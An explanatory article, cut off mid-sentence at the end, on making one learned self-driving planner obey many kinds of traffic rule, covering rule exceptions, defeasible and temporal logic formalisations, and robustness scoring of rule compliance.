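# Teaching one learned driving model to obey many kinds of traffic rule among human drivers

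## What does it mean for one driving model to obey many traffic rules?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without help from a person. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had covered more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Self-driving cars operate in mixed traffic, sharing the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and are subject to traffic law that legislators wrote for human drivers. That law requires them to obey speed limits and stop signs, give way, signal in good time, follow a police officer's hand signals and keep a safe distance. Engineers have traditionally written separate code for each rule. A newer approach trains a single model to drive and relies on it to obey all the rules together.

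### From sensors to steering

Most driving software works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a van, a cyclist or a red light, and localisation finds the position on a map of the car being driven, called the ego vehicle. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses what the ego vehicle does next, and control software converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. For Autoware, an open-source driving platform, *Planning component design* specifies that the planner outputs a trajectory, usually ten seconds long, with a position, speed and acceleration for every tenth of a second.

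Machine learning can enter this chain at more than one point. In the mildest version in Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, a neural network replaces only the hand-written planning code. It takes the ego vehicle's position on the map, boxes around the other road users and the state of the traffic lights, and outputs a trajectory. In the most radical version, usually called end-to-end, one network turns sensor data into a trajectory without a separate perception stage.

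The planner is a policy, a function from the current situation to an action. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, write it as φ: s → a, where the state s is what the car observes of the traffic around it and the action a is an acceleration and a steering angle. φ can be a formula written by an engineer, but in a learned planner it is a neural network whose parameters are set by training.

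### A van in the lane

A delivery van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane on a two-way British road while its driver delivers parcels. Double white lines run down the middle of the road, and the one nearer the ego vehicle is solid. The lane is too narrow for the ego vehicle to pass the van without crossing the solid line. Beyond the van, several human-driven cars approach in the opposite lane.

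The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, covers nearly every part of this scene. Rule 129 forbids drivers to cross or straddle a solid line on the near side, but lets them cross if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. Rule 163 advises drivers to give way to oncoming vehicles before passing an obstruction on their own side. So the ego vehicle should wait behind the van, let the oncoming cars through, signal and go round. The first oncoming driver may slow down and flash the headlights, but Rule 111 warns drivers never to assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed.

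Small changes in the facts change the answer. If the obstacle were a cyclist riding at 12 mph instead of the van, the exception would not apply, because it covers cyclists only at 10 mph or less. Where the law has no exception for stationary vehicles, the planner must either break a rule or wait behind the van, a choice that depends on which rules take priority.

A policy might learn to handle the van through imitation learning, in which engineers collect recordings of people driving and adjust the policy's parameters until its output matches what those people did. Given enough recordings of drivers who wait behind a van and then pull round it, the policy should do the same. It will also reproduce bad habits. Autoware's documentation gives the example of human drivers who fail to stop at stop signs. A policy that simply copies them may also learn not to stop.

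Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with trial and error, normally in a simulator. At each step the policy receives a state (here the positions and speeds of the van, the ego vehicle and the oncoming cars, and the type of line), takes an action such as waiting or pulling out, and receives a numerical reward. An engineer might add points for progress, subtract many for a collision and subtract some for crossing the line while a car is coming. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company now trains its driving model partly this way, with rewards and penalties in simulation, whereas it once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving.

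Testing also comes in two forms. In open-loop evaluation, engineers replay a recorded scene and compare the planner's output with what the human driver did. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner proposes. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner's actions change what happens next. If the ego vehicle pulls out too early, the oncoming car brakes, and the planner has to cope with the result. The difference matters a good deal for traffic rules, because whether the ego vehicle gave way depends on whether somebody else had to brake or swerve for it, and replayed cars can't react to the ego vehicle.

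### Kinds of traffic rule

The van scene involves a prohibition and a duty to give way. Traffic law also contains other kinds of rule, and they differ in what information a planner needs and when.

Numerical limits look like the easiest rules to obey, because a planner only has to compare two numbers. Finding the right limit is more work, because it depends on the lighting, the signs, the country and even the load. Under Rule 124 of the Highway Code, the limit on roads with street lights is generally 30 mph, or 20 mph in Wales, unless signs show otherwise. A car on an ordinary single carriageway may do 60 mph, but only 50 mph if it is towing a caravan.

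Prohibited manoeuvres concern where a car may go. At a British box junction, which is marked with criss-cross yellow lines, Rule 174 forbids drivers to enter until their exit is clear. A driver turning right may still enter and wait if the only obstruction is oncoming traffic or other right-turning vehicles. So the planner must detect whether something is blocking the car and identify what it is.

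With rights of way, the ego vehicle's duty depends on another person's position or intention. Under Rule 195 of the Code, drivers approaching a zebra crossing *should* give way to pedestrians waiting to cross and *must* give way once a pedestrian has moved onto the crossing. The Code uses "should" for advice and "MUST", in capitals, for legal duties, and it cites the statute behind each duty.

Some duties extend over time, so no single moment shows whether a driver has met them. California's Vehicle Code requires a driver to signal continuously for the last 100 feet before a turn. At 30 mph a car covers that distance in a little over two seconds, so a planner that settles on the turn one second beforehand has already broken the rule. *Failing to Signal* (Brown, 2026), a briefing from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's office, explains that the duty applies only if the movement may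 affect another vehicle. In one case a driver changed lanes with a patrol car about 100 feet behind, and the court held that the law required a signal. In another, the only other vehicle was an oncoming patrol car about 55 feet away. The driver turned right, away from its path, and the court found no possible violation.

Other rules set a standard without defining exactly what meets it. Rule 126 of the Highway Code advises drivers to leave enough space to "pull up safely" if the vehicle in front suddenly slows. It recommends a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. A planner that follows this advice needs an estimate of how slippery the road is, and someone has to choose how much to lengthen the gap in response.

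Maps don't show temporary orders. Drivers must obey signals from police officers and the signs of school crossing patrols (Rule 105), as well as temporary traffic signals and signs (Rule 109). The planner receives these only through perception, often a few seconds before they apply.

Finally, traffic law varies by place and changes over time. New York State lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign prohibits it, according to the New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signal indications*. In a city of one million or more people, the turn is illegal unless a local law permits it, and a school bus with pupils aboard may never turn right on red. The lower Welsh speed limit dates only from September 2023, according to the Highway Code's *Updates*.

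These categories are rough, and a rule can fit several of them. The solid-line rule, for example, is a prohibition, but its exceptions contain a number (10 mph) and a vague standard ("clear").

### One model, or a module for each rule

A driving model obeys a traffic rule if its driving meets the rule's requirement in every situation where the rule's trigger condition holds and its exception does not. One model obeys many rules if a single set of trained parameters achieves this for all of them. The model need not contain the rules in readable form, but its input must contain the facts on which the triggers and exceptions depend. For example, whether a driver in New York State may turn right on red depends partly on the city's population. Camera images of a junction do not show that population, so a model that receives only those images cannot reliably follow the rule.

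The older alternative is to write a module by hand for each rule. The part of Autoware's rule-based planner that limits the car's speed to comply with traffic rules has fourteen modules, nine of which run by default. The fourteen include separate modules for stop lines, traffic lights, intersections, and areas where stopping is illegal.

Autoware's *Crosswalk* documentation shows what a single one of these involves. The module estimates how long the ego vehicle and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. It inserts a stop if the two times are close, but not if one party will be well past the point before the other arrives. The module also handles special cases. Somebody who stands near a crossing without meaning to cross would hold the car there indefinitely, so a timer releases it. Perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, so an optional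 setting makes the module ignore stationary objects that suddenly appear at crossings with traffic lights. The module has more than fifty settings, yet it still yields too readily in some cases and not readily enough in others. This is mainly because it runs before the planner stages that set the ego vehicle's real speed, so it has to assume a constant one. Better tuning would not fix this, because the problem comes from dividing the planner into modules.

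Modules are still attractive. An engineer can read one, test it alone, switch it off for a private road with no crossings, or rewrite it when the law changes. If the car fails to stop, there is a specific piece of code to check. The risk comes from the number of modules and how they combine, since fourteen modules make 91 pairs. Suppose the van has stopped just before a zebra crossing, where drivers must not overtake the vehicle nearest the crossing. The code for steering round parked vehicles and the code for crossings now apply to the same few metres of road, and an engineer needs to have foreseen the overlap.

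A single learned model produces one trajectory from the whole scene, so nobody has to write out the combinations of rules. Merging, edging past obstacles and giving way are hard to specify by hand, and Autoware's developers expect a learned planner to learn them from human driving data, including the local styles of different cities. Waymo reports a similar lesson from perception. It once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green, which it calls "modular spaghetti", and has moved to fewer, larger models.

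The risk is that nobody can inspect the model rule by rule. If it swings round the van into oncoming traffic, there is no code for solid lines that engineers can correct. They can retrain it on more examples of vans, but then they have to check that its behaviour at zebra crossings has not changed.

For this reason, developers often pair a learned planner with a separate component that checks or constrains its output. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a planner made of a single neural network and a light layer of hand-written rules, which guaranteed, for instance, a minimum stopping distance from a red light. Waymo runs a separate validation layer, itself partly learned, that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* design includes a selector that discards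 rule-breaking trajectories before picking one. Version 2.0.0 does not yet launch the selector, however, and the hand-written planner remains the default.

Companies disagree about whether the outside layer is necessary. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and the company's post gives no figures comparing the two designs. Waymo's experience deserves weight, but this is one competitor's judgement. A hand-written checker also needs its own statement of every rule it enforces, which brings back some of the labour that the single model was supposed to save.

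There has been relatively little research on making one model obey the whole range of traffic rules. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that integrating "diverse semantic traffic rules" into decision-making with a unified model "remains underexplored". A semantic rule is stated in terms of meaning, such as "yield to a pedestrian waiting to cross", rather than measured quantities. Cai, Liu and colleagues argue that hand-crafted logic can encode traffic rules but is hard to extend to a whole traffic code or adapt to another city's. They add that learned planners adapt better to changing traffic, but that research on them has seldom included the law's many kinds of provision, from binding duties to safety advice. The paper's own approach uses a language model to judge candidate manoeuvres against retrieved regulations.

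The remark comes from a short review of related work, which is hardly a measurement of the field, but other evidence supports it. Cai and colleagues list three earlier collections of rule-based test scenarios, which cover 24, 27 and 54 rules, compared with 562 in theirs. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, also find that most studies cover only a subset of the rules, such as those for motorways or basic traffic signals. Companies may well be further along. Waymo trains its large driving models to produce "safe, comfortable, and compliant" behaviour, but it has not published a rule-by-rule account of how far they comply.

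## Why are traffic rules and their exceptions hard to state exactly?

Researchers have formalised so few traffic rules partly because the work is slow. Manas and colleagues call encoding a whole traffic code arduous. The wording of the law also causes problems that extra labour doesn't solve.

Henry Prakken, who studies computer models of legal reasoning, examined that wording in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), a case study of the Netherlands. He found traffic law easier to handle than most law. The Dutch regulations are fairly short, seldom change and mostly give concrete instructions, because people need clear rules to coordinate safely in traffic. They hardly ever depend on a driver's state of mind. But he also found vague terms, conflicting rules, a general clause that can override all the specific rules, and words that any person understands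 but that refer to things a machine has to recognise from sensor data.

### Triggers without clear edges

In January 2022 the UK government changed the Highway Code so that traffic should give way to people "crossing or waiting to cross" at a junction. A planner can tell from a person's position whether they are crossing, but whether they are waiting to cross depends on their intention. Somebody at the kerb may be looking for a gap in the traffic or for a taxi, and the phrase doesn't specify how near the road they must stand or which way they must face.

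*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) translates three British junction rules into logic. Its model of the road has lanes and crossings but no pavements, so it cannot represent a pedestrian about to step into the road. The paper instead treats the pedestrian as a static object, a sort of virtual crosswalk that appears whenever somebody wishes to cross. This makes the formula exact, but some other part of the system has to decide who wishes to cross.

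Other triggers depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires a driver turning left to yield to an oncoming vehicle near enough to be "an immediate hazard". Whether a car 60 metres away is a hazard depends on its speed and how quickly the ego vehicle will clear the junction.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

Germany's traffic code, the StVO, words its rule on following distance much as the Highway Code does, and requires "a sufficient distance" to stop safely. A program needs a number. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed v, the ego vehicle takes t seconds to react, and the two cars can brake at a_ego and a_lead. The smallest gap that avoids a collision when both brake to a halt is then

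d = v·t + v²/(2·a_ego) − v²/(2·a_lead)

At 30 m/s (67 mph), with a reaction time of one second and both cars braking at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 30 metres. If worn tyres limit the ego vehicle to 6 m/s², the gap rises to 49 metres. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) point out in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that published versions of this rule calculate the distance differently, and that nobody has clearly defined how to estimate the hardest possible braking.

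Some traffic rules give no exact number, and courts only sometimes supply one. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle's, and German courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the one for lorries. The StVO also lets drivers stop keeping to the right "if traffic density justifies" it, but they found no value for this that a self-driving car could use. Their formal version counts traffic as dense when at least N vehicles are within a radius r, and an engineer still has to choose N and r.

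Legislators can also avoid a numerical threshold by defining a duty in terms of the effect of a driver's action. *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* forbid a driver to cross the line at a British stop sign in a way likely to make another driver "change its speed or course in order to avoid an accident". To apply this rule, the planner must predict how the other driver will respond.

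Prakken argues that engineers can choose a policy that complies with a vague legal term without working out the term's full meaning. For example, they could choose a following distance that any court would accept. He suggests that government and industry agree on standards for this. But a cautious policy can also break the law. Prakken cites a Google self-driving car that California police stopped for driving too slowly. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on 35 mph roads, and this one was doing 24 mph with a queue behind it. California forbids driving so slowly as to impede the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic", which is just as vague as a safe distance.

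### Where exceptions come from

Some traffic rules include their own exceptions. German drivers must keep right, but in towns they may choose their lane on multi-lane roads other than motorways. Outside towns, on roads with three lanes in their direction, they may stay in the middle lane if there is even occasionally a vehicle in the right-hand lane. Esterle and colleagues handle these exceptions by splitting each rule into a premise and a conclusion, then adding the negation of every exception to the premise. They also had to write a separate rule to keep out of the left-most lane, which the three-lane exception implies.

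Another rule or a person with authority can also create an exception. Dutch drivers must not block a junction, and they must follow police officers' instructions. If an officer stops a car in the middle of a junction, the two rules conflict, and another article of Dutch law gives the officer's instruction priority. Dutch law also specifies that signs override general rules and that temporary signs override permanent ones.

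The legal text sometimes does not rank conflicting rules. Dutch drivers who are reversing, turning or changing lanes must give way to all other traffic, but only a 2002 Supreme Court decision established that this duty overrides the other priority rules. Esterle and colleagues found a similar, unresolved conflict in Germany. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, yet where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn. The StVO does not make the second rule an exception to the first. A planner therefore needs its own priority order for such cases.

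The law may also excuse a violation. Prakken's example is a driver who safely runs a red light because an injured passenger has to reach hospital quickly. Dutch law sets the red-light rule aside if breaking it is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. No traffic regulation lists the situations that qualify, so an engineer cannot add them all to the rule's premise beforehand.

Some violations are socially acceptable even though the law does not excuse them, such as keeping up with a queue that is moving a few miles per hour over the limit. Prakken thinks self-driving cars should balance the law against such conventions, and he calls their behaviour "rule-guided" rather than rule-governed. Speeding is harder to defend for a company that programs its cars to do it than for a driver who drifts over the limit, because the company has decided on it in advance and the driver has only made a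 small lapse.

### Duties and advice

Ignoring one of the Highway Code's "should" rules is not an offence, but Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code* explains that it can still affect the outcome of a criminal or civil case. The duty to give way to people waiting at junctions is one of these rules.

The same instruction can have different legal force in different countries. The British Highway Code advises drivers to travel at a speed that lets them "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear", while Dutch law makes almost the same instruction a binding duty. The British advice isn't entirely optional, because Rule 144 makes it an offence to drive "without due care and attention", and a court may consider the advice when deciding what due care required.

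A checker that labels each trajectory legal or illegal cannot handle advisory rules well. It will reject lawful driving if it treats them as binding, but leaving them out means it will pass driving that a court might later hold against the operator.

### Why "if p then q" fails

Lawyers and drivers handle exceptions through defeasible reasoning, in which a person draws a conclusion from the available facts and withdraws it when new facts undermine it. For example, a person who sees a solid line concludes that the ego vehicle may not cross it. If they then learn that the van ahead has stopped for a delivery and the opposite lane is empty, they conclude that the ego vehicle may cross.

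Classical logic does not let an exception override a rule. Let p stand for "the near line is solid" and q for "the ego vehicle must not cross", and write the rule as p → q. If p is true, q follows whatever other facts the planner receives, because adding premises never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Now let r stand for "crossing is safe, and necessary to pass a stationary vehicle", and add the exception as a second rule, r → ¬q. When p and r are both true, the two rules imply both q and ¬q, which is a contradiction. In classical logic, any statement, including "the ego vehicle may drive on the pavement", follows from a contradiction.

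Rewriting the rule as (p ∧ ¬r) → q removes the contradiction. But the British solid-line rule has eight exceptions, so the premise becomes p ∧ ¬r₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬r₈, and somebody has to edit it whenever the legislature adds another. A more awkward problem is that the planner must establish that all eight exceptions are absent before it can conclude that the rule applies. If it can't tell whether a man in a yellow jacket is a police officer, it can't use the formula to decide whether it may cross the line.

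In a defeasible logic, meeting a rule's condition is enough to draw its conclusion provisionally, and an exception takes priority if its own condition turns out to be true. Prakken considers this part of the problem essentially solved, because legal logicians have well-understood systems for storing rules with priorities and can automatically translate them into rules with explicit exception clauses. He favours first writing the rules to follow the structure of the statute and then compiling them into the explicit form, so that engineers can link each behaviour of the car to a particular rule.

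*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how a researcher named Bhuiyan encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations and permissions to defeasible logic. To check the results, Bhuiyan asked domain experts to interpret simulated overtaking scenarios. The logic also needed an ontology, a structured description of the surroundings, to collect the facts that the rules refer to.

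Such a logic also cannot detect an exception that nobody has programmed. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids drivers to endanger or impede traffic, and it overrides any specific rule that would require them to do so. A reasoner can apply Article 5 only after something else has determined that there is a danger.

### The blocked lane in full

The van scene from the previous section shows how many facts a single exception can require. The 2016 regulations oblige drivers to keep a solid near-side line on their right. They may cross it "if it is safe to do so and if necessary to do so" for one of these reasons:

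- to reach a side road or adjacent premises
- to pass a stationary vehicle
- because of circumstances outside the driver's control
- to avoid an accident
- to pass a working road maintenance vehicle that displays the prescribed sign and is moving at 10 mph or less
- to pass a pedal cycle moving at 10 mph or less (or, in England since July 2020, an electric scooter in an official trial)
- to pass a horse that somebody is riding or leading at 10 mph or less
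- to obey a uniformed police or traffic officer, or a traffic warden

Rule 129 of the Highway Code summarises only five of the eight exceptions. It leaves out accidents, circumstances outside the driver's control and officers' directions, so an engineer working from it alone might build a car that will not cross the line to avoid a child. The Code also requires the road to be "clear", whereas the regulations require crossing to be safe. If there is one oncoming car half a mile away, crossing the line may be safe without the road being clear.

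To pass the van lawfully, the planner has to know:

- which country it is in, and which version of the regulations is in force
- whether the road has double white lines here, and whether the nearer one is solid in its direction of travel
- whether the obstacle is a vehicle, and whether it is stationary
- how much of the lane is free, how wide the ego vehicle is, and whether the van is about to move
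- where each oncoming vehicle is and how fast it is travelling
- how far it can see past the van, how long the van is, and whether there is room to pull in beyond it
- whether anybody is overtaking from behind or may step out from beside the van
- whether an officer is directing traffic

The fourth item matters more than it seems to. A van at the back of a queue for a red light is a stationary vehicle, so without the word "necessary" the exception would let the ego vehicle overtake the whole queue. The planner therefore has to work out *why* the van has stopped. If a fallen tree is blocking the lane, the stationary-vehicle exception doesn't apply, and the planner has to rely on the much vaguer "circumstances outside the control of the driver".

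The planner has to predict oncoming traffic to judge whether crossing is safe. If the manoeuvre covers 30 metres at an average of 5 m/s, it takes six seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 80 metres in that time, so the ego vehicle needs roughly 110 metres of empty road, plus a margin, before it pulls out. If the van or a bend hides part of that distance, the planner can't establish that crossing is safe.

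Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, in *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making*, use the German version of this scene as their main example. In ordinary language, their rule lets a driver cross the line to pass an obstacle or stationary vehicle if it is unpredictable when the lane will clear, crossing is safe and there is no oncoming traffic. The formal version requires the vehicle ahead to be "inoperative", which excludes a delivery van in good working order, and it treats crossing as safe whenever there is no oncoming vehicle.

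Their logical reasoner also treats any fact that the system has not retrieved as false. It is sensible to assume that no police officer is present, since most roads have none, but dangerous to assume that no car is oncoming, because the rule then permits crossing when the system has failed to detect one. A planner needs a separate default for each fact, chosen according to how harmful a mistake would be.

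### The school bus in full

Section 545.066 of the Texas code requires a driver approaching a school bus from either direction to stop before reaching it if the bus has stopped on the highway "to receive or discharge a student" and is operating its visual signal. The driver may not proceed until the bus "resumes motion", the bus driver signals them to go, or the visual signal is off. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250.

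Under the exception, a driver on a highway with separate roadways need not stop for a bus on a different roadway. If the highway is controlled-access, the driver also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross. Under the statute, roadways are separate only if a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier or a "clearly indicated dividing section constructed to impede vehicular traffic" lies between them. A left-turn lane alone does not make them separate.

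| Part of the rule | What the planner must know |
|---|---|
| Version | Whether it is in Texas, and which text is in force |
| Duty to stop | Whether the vehicle is a school bus; whether it has stopped on the highway for a student; whether its visual signal is operating; whether the ego vehicle is approaching and has not yet reached it |
| Separate roadways | What lies between the two directions of traffic; which roadway the bus is on |
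| Controlled-access highway | Whether the highway is of this type; whether the bus is in a loading zone that is part of the highway or next to it; whether pedestrians may cross there |
| Release | Whether the bus has moved off, its driver has signalled the ego vehicle to proceed, or the visual signal has gone off |

A planner that meets an oncoming bus may have to revise its decision twice. Flashing lights on the bus mean the car must stop, but a strip in the middle of the road between them removes that duty, unless the strip is only a left-turn lane. The planner must also decide early, because at 45 mph, with a second to react and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs nearly 90 metres to stop. Once the car has stopped, the planner must keep a record of why, because the duty lasts until one of the three release events. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "until", suits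 this part of the rule well.

Georgia's version, in Justia's *GA Code § 40-6-163* (2021), does not let drivers proceed when the bus driver signals, so a car that follows the Texas rule could move off illegally in Georgia. Georgia has also changed how its rule treats turn lanes twice. Drivers used to have to stop for a bus on the other side of a turn lane. According to School Transportation News' *New Georgia Law Changes Definition of Illegal School Bus Passing*, a law that took effect on 1 July 2018 extended the exception to highways "divided by a turn lane".

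That August the Georgia Attorney General's *Unofficial Opinion U2018-2* (2018) confirmed that drivers no longer had to stop. It rested on the argument that the new words would otherwise have no effect, even though the state's general definition of a divided highway still required a physical divider or an intervening space. On 15 February 2019 the governor signed an amendment, effective immediately, that requires a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier. For seven and a half months, drivers did not have to stop for the same bus on the same road where they had to stop before and have had to since. A model trained on recordings of good driving from that period would learn to break the current law.

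### Don't human drivers manage without exact rules?

People learn to drive from a short handbook and some practice, and few could list the exceptions to the solid-line rule. If they can drive acceptably without an exact statement of the law, perhaps a learned planner can too.

Human drivers do not always know the exceptions to a rule. In Honest John's *Revealed* (2025), a motoring advice page, a driver describes long queues behind cyclists on a road with double white lines. The driver believes that overtaking them there is illegal, has seen others do it anyway, and hopes that the police would "use some common sense". The reply quotes Rule 129, which makes an exception for slow cyclists. Some of these drivers were probably obeying a stricter rule than the real one, and others were probably relying on police discretion.

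Still, the objection is right about driving itself, because the difficulties above don't prove that a planner must contain formal rules to behave lawfully. Prakken accepts this and distinguishes three designs: engineers can build compliance in and verify it beforehand, give the car the ability to reason about the law as it drives, or train it on many cases. He allows that training may suit cars better than a robot that has to handle everyday life.

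But he argues that all three designs need a formal statement of the law, because somebody has to validate the car's behaviour and update it when the law changes. Whether a manoeuvre is lawful often depends on which of several rules takes priority, so a tester can't check the rules one by one.

Driving examiners and judges assess compliance without formulas. A panel of lawyers could do the same for a few hundred test scenarios, but not for millions of simulated miles or for reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical reward at every step. People also use common sense in cases that lawmakers did not foresee. A badly chosen threshold affects a whole fleet rather than the single car of a driver who misreads a rule.

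Testing at that scale needs formal rules, but they don't have to capture the whole law. A checker could pass gaps that are clearly safe, fail gaps that are clearly too short, and send the rest to a person. How much work this saves depends on how many cases the person has to review, probably few for speed limits and many for "waiting to cross".

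## How is a conditional traffic rule written in logic?

Most researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic so that a program can check them. They break a rule into short statements about the scene, each true or false at a given moment, and write a formula that specifies how these statements must relate over time.

### From one moment to a whole drive

The short statements are predicates, such as "the light for this lane is red". Four connectives combine them:

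- ¬p, "not p", is true when p is false.
- p ∧ q, "p and q", is true when both are true.
- p ∨ q, "p or q", is true when at least one is true.
- p ⇒ q, "if p then q", is false only when p is true and q is false.

The conditional p → q means the same as ¬p ∨ q. It is true whenever p is false, so a car facing a green light satisfies "if the light is red, do not cross the line" whether or not it crosses.

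Linear temporal logic adds operators for time. It treats a drive as a row of snapshots, and its operators cover the current snapshot and those that follow:

- G p, "always p": p is true now and in every later snapshot.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or in at least one later snapshot.
- X p, "next p": p is true in the next snapshot.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every snapshot before that.

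In the Texas school bus rule, for example, an ego vehicle that has stopped for the bus must satisfy *standstill* U *released*, where *released* stands for any of the three events that end the duty. The operator U ("until") requires the release to happen, so a recording that ends with the vehicle still waiting would count as a violation unless the engineer uses a weaker version that also accepts waiting to the end.

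In temporal logic, the premise p and conclusion q into which Esterle and colleagues split each rule become G(p ⇒ q), or "always, if p then q". For a red light this gives

G(red ⇒ ¬cross)

where *cross* means that the ego vehicle is crossing the stop line. Germany has an exception to this rule. A sign with a green arrow lets traffic turn right on red after stopping. Let *arrow* stand for "the ego vehicle is turning right at a green-arrow sign". The exception goes into the premise with a "not" in front of it:

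G((red ∧ ¬arrow) ⇒ ¬cross)

Suppose that a car turning right at such a sign crosses the line on red in the third snapshot of a recording.

| Snapshot | red | arrow | cross | red ⇒ ¬cross | (red ∧ ¬arrow) ⇒ ¬cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | true | **false** | true |

An "always" formula holds only if every row is true, so the drive breaks the first formula and satisfies the second. Both formulas impose the same duty, but they apply it to different sets of snapshots.

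The second formula places no requirement on a car turning right at the sign, although German law still requires the car to stop first. Requiring that stop takes another rule, which is easy to forget, such as G((red ∧ arrow ∧ cross) ⇒ O stopped), where O is a past operator meaning "at least once before now". *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) puts the green arrow into the premise of its red-light rule in the same way and covers cars at the sign in a separate priority rule. None of the paper's five rules checks that such a car has stopped.

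### Time limits and measured quantities

Linear temporal logic can express order but not duration, so a car that must "eventually" stop could do so an hour later. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, so F[0,3] p means "p becomes true within three seconds".

The stop-sign rule of Maierhofer and colleagues uses such an interval. If the ego vehicle passes the line at a stop sign, and no working traffic light controls the junction, then at some earlier time it must have stood still in front of the line for three seconds:

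G((pass-line ∧ stop-sign ∧ ¬traffic-light) ⇒ O(G[0,3](line-in-front ∧ standstill)))

A time interval can also limit how long an exception lasts. Drivers must keep a safe distance from the car in front, but they can lose that distance through no fault of their own when another car cuts in. So *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) adds to the rule's premise the condition that the other car did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds. The ego vehicle has those three seconds to restore the gap before the rule applies again.

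Signal temporal logic keeps the intervals and builds its predicates from measured quantities. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, defines a predicate as f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) holds the measurements at time t and f turns them into a single number. For example, "the speed is at most 10 m/s" becomes 10 − v(t) ≥ 0. The only basic temporal operator in the definition is "until", and the others are derived from it. "Eventually p" is defined as "true until p", and "always p" as "not eventually not p".

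### How badly did the car break the rule?

With measured quantities, a checker can compute more than a yes or no. The robustness of a formula, written ρ, is a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it breaks it. The further the number is from zero, the wider the margin. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, a system for testing driving software against traffic law, give the standard definitions:

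- For a threshold such as v ≤ 10, ρ is the distance to the threshold, 10 − v.
- For "not p", ρ is −ρ(p).
- For "p and q", ρ is the smaller of ρ(p) and ρ(q). For "p or q", it is the larger.
- For "always p", ρ is the minimum of ρ(p) over time. For "eventually p", it is the maximum.

An implication p ⇒ q is the same as ¬p ∨ q, so a car can satisfy a conditional rule by keeping the condition p false or by making the requirement q true. The rule's robustness is the larger of the two margins, −ρ(p) and ρ(q).

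Suppose a temporary limit of 10 m/s applies within 50 metres of roadworks. The rule is G(d ≤ 50 ⇒ v ≤ 10), where d is the distance to the roadworks in metres. A car approaches at 17 m/s and brakes steadily at 2 m/s².

| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | Trigger, 50 − d | Duty, 10 − v | Implication, max(d − 50, 10 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 17 | −35 | −7 | 35 |
| 1 | 69 | 15 | −19 | −5 | 19 |
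| 2 | 55 | 13 | −5 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 43 | 11 | 7 | −1 | **−1** |
| 4 | 33 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

For the first two seconds, the car is above the roadworks speed limit but hasn't reached the roadworks, so the implication holds. At three seconds, it is inside the zone and 1 m/s over the limit. The "always" operator takes the minimum of the last column, so the robustness of the whole trajectory is −1, and the car has broken the rule.

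The sign of the robustness is easier to interpret than its size. The snapshots in the table are a second apart and miss the worst moment. With a snapshot every tenth of a second, the robustness would be −1.8. The units matter too, because the calculation compares metres with metres per second. If the engineer measured the distance in kilometres, the entry at three seconds and the final result would both be −0.007 for the same drive. The minimum also doesn't measure how long a violation lasts, so a car that exceeds a limit by 1 m/s for one second gets the same score as one that does so for an hour.

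Robustness is still useful because it shows whether a search algorithm is getting closer to a violation. It could therefore also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning.

### How often do human drivers break the formal rules?

Researchers have tested several sets of formal rules on recordings of ordinary traffic, which checks the formulas as well as the drivers. Esterle and colleagues point out that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula is wrong.

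They wrote six rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic. These cover passing on the right, the gap to the car behind when changing lanes, the speed advantage needed to overtake, the distance to the car in front, accelerating while another car overtakes, and merging in turn. With its exceptions, the ban on passing on the right has roughly this form:

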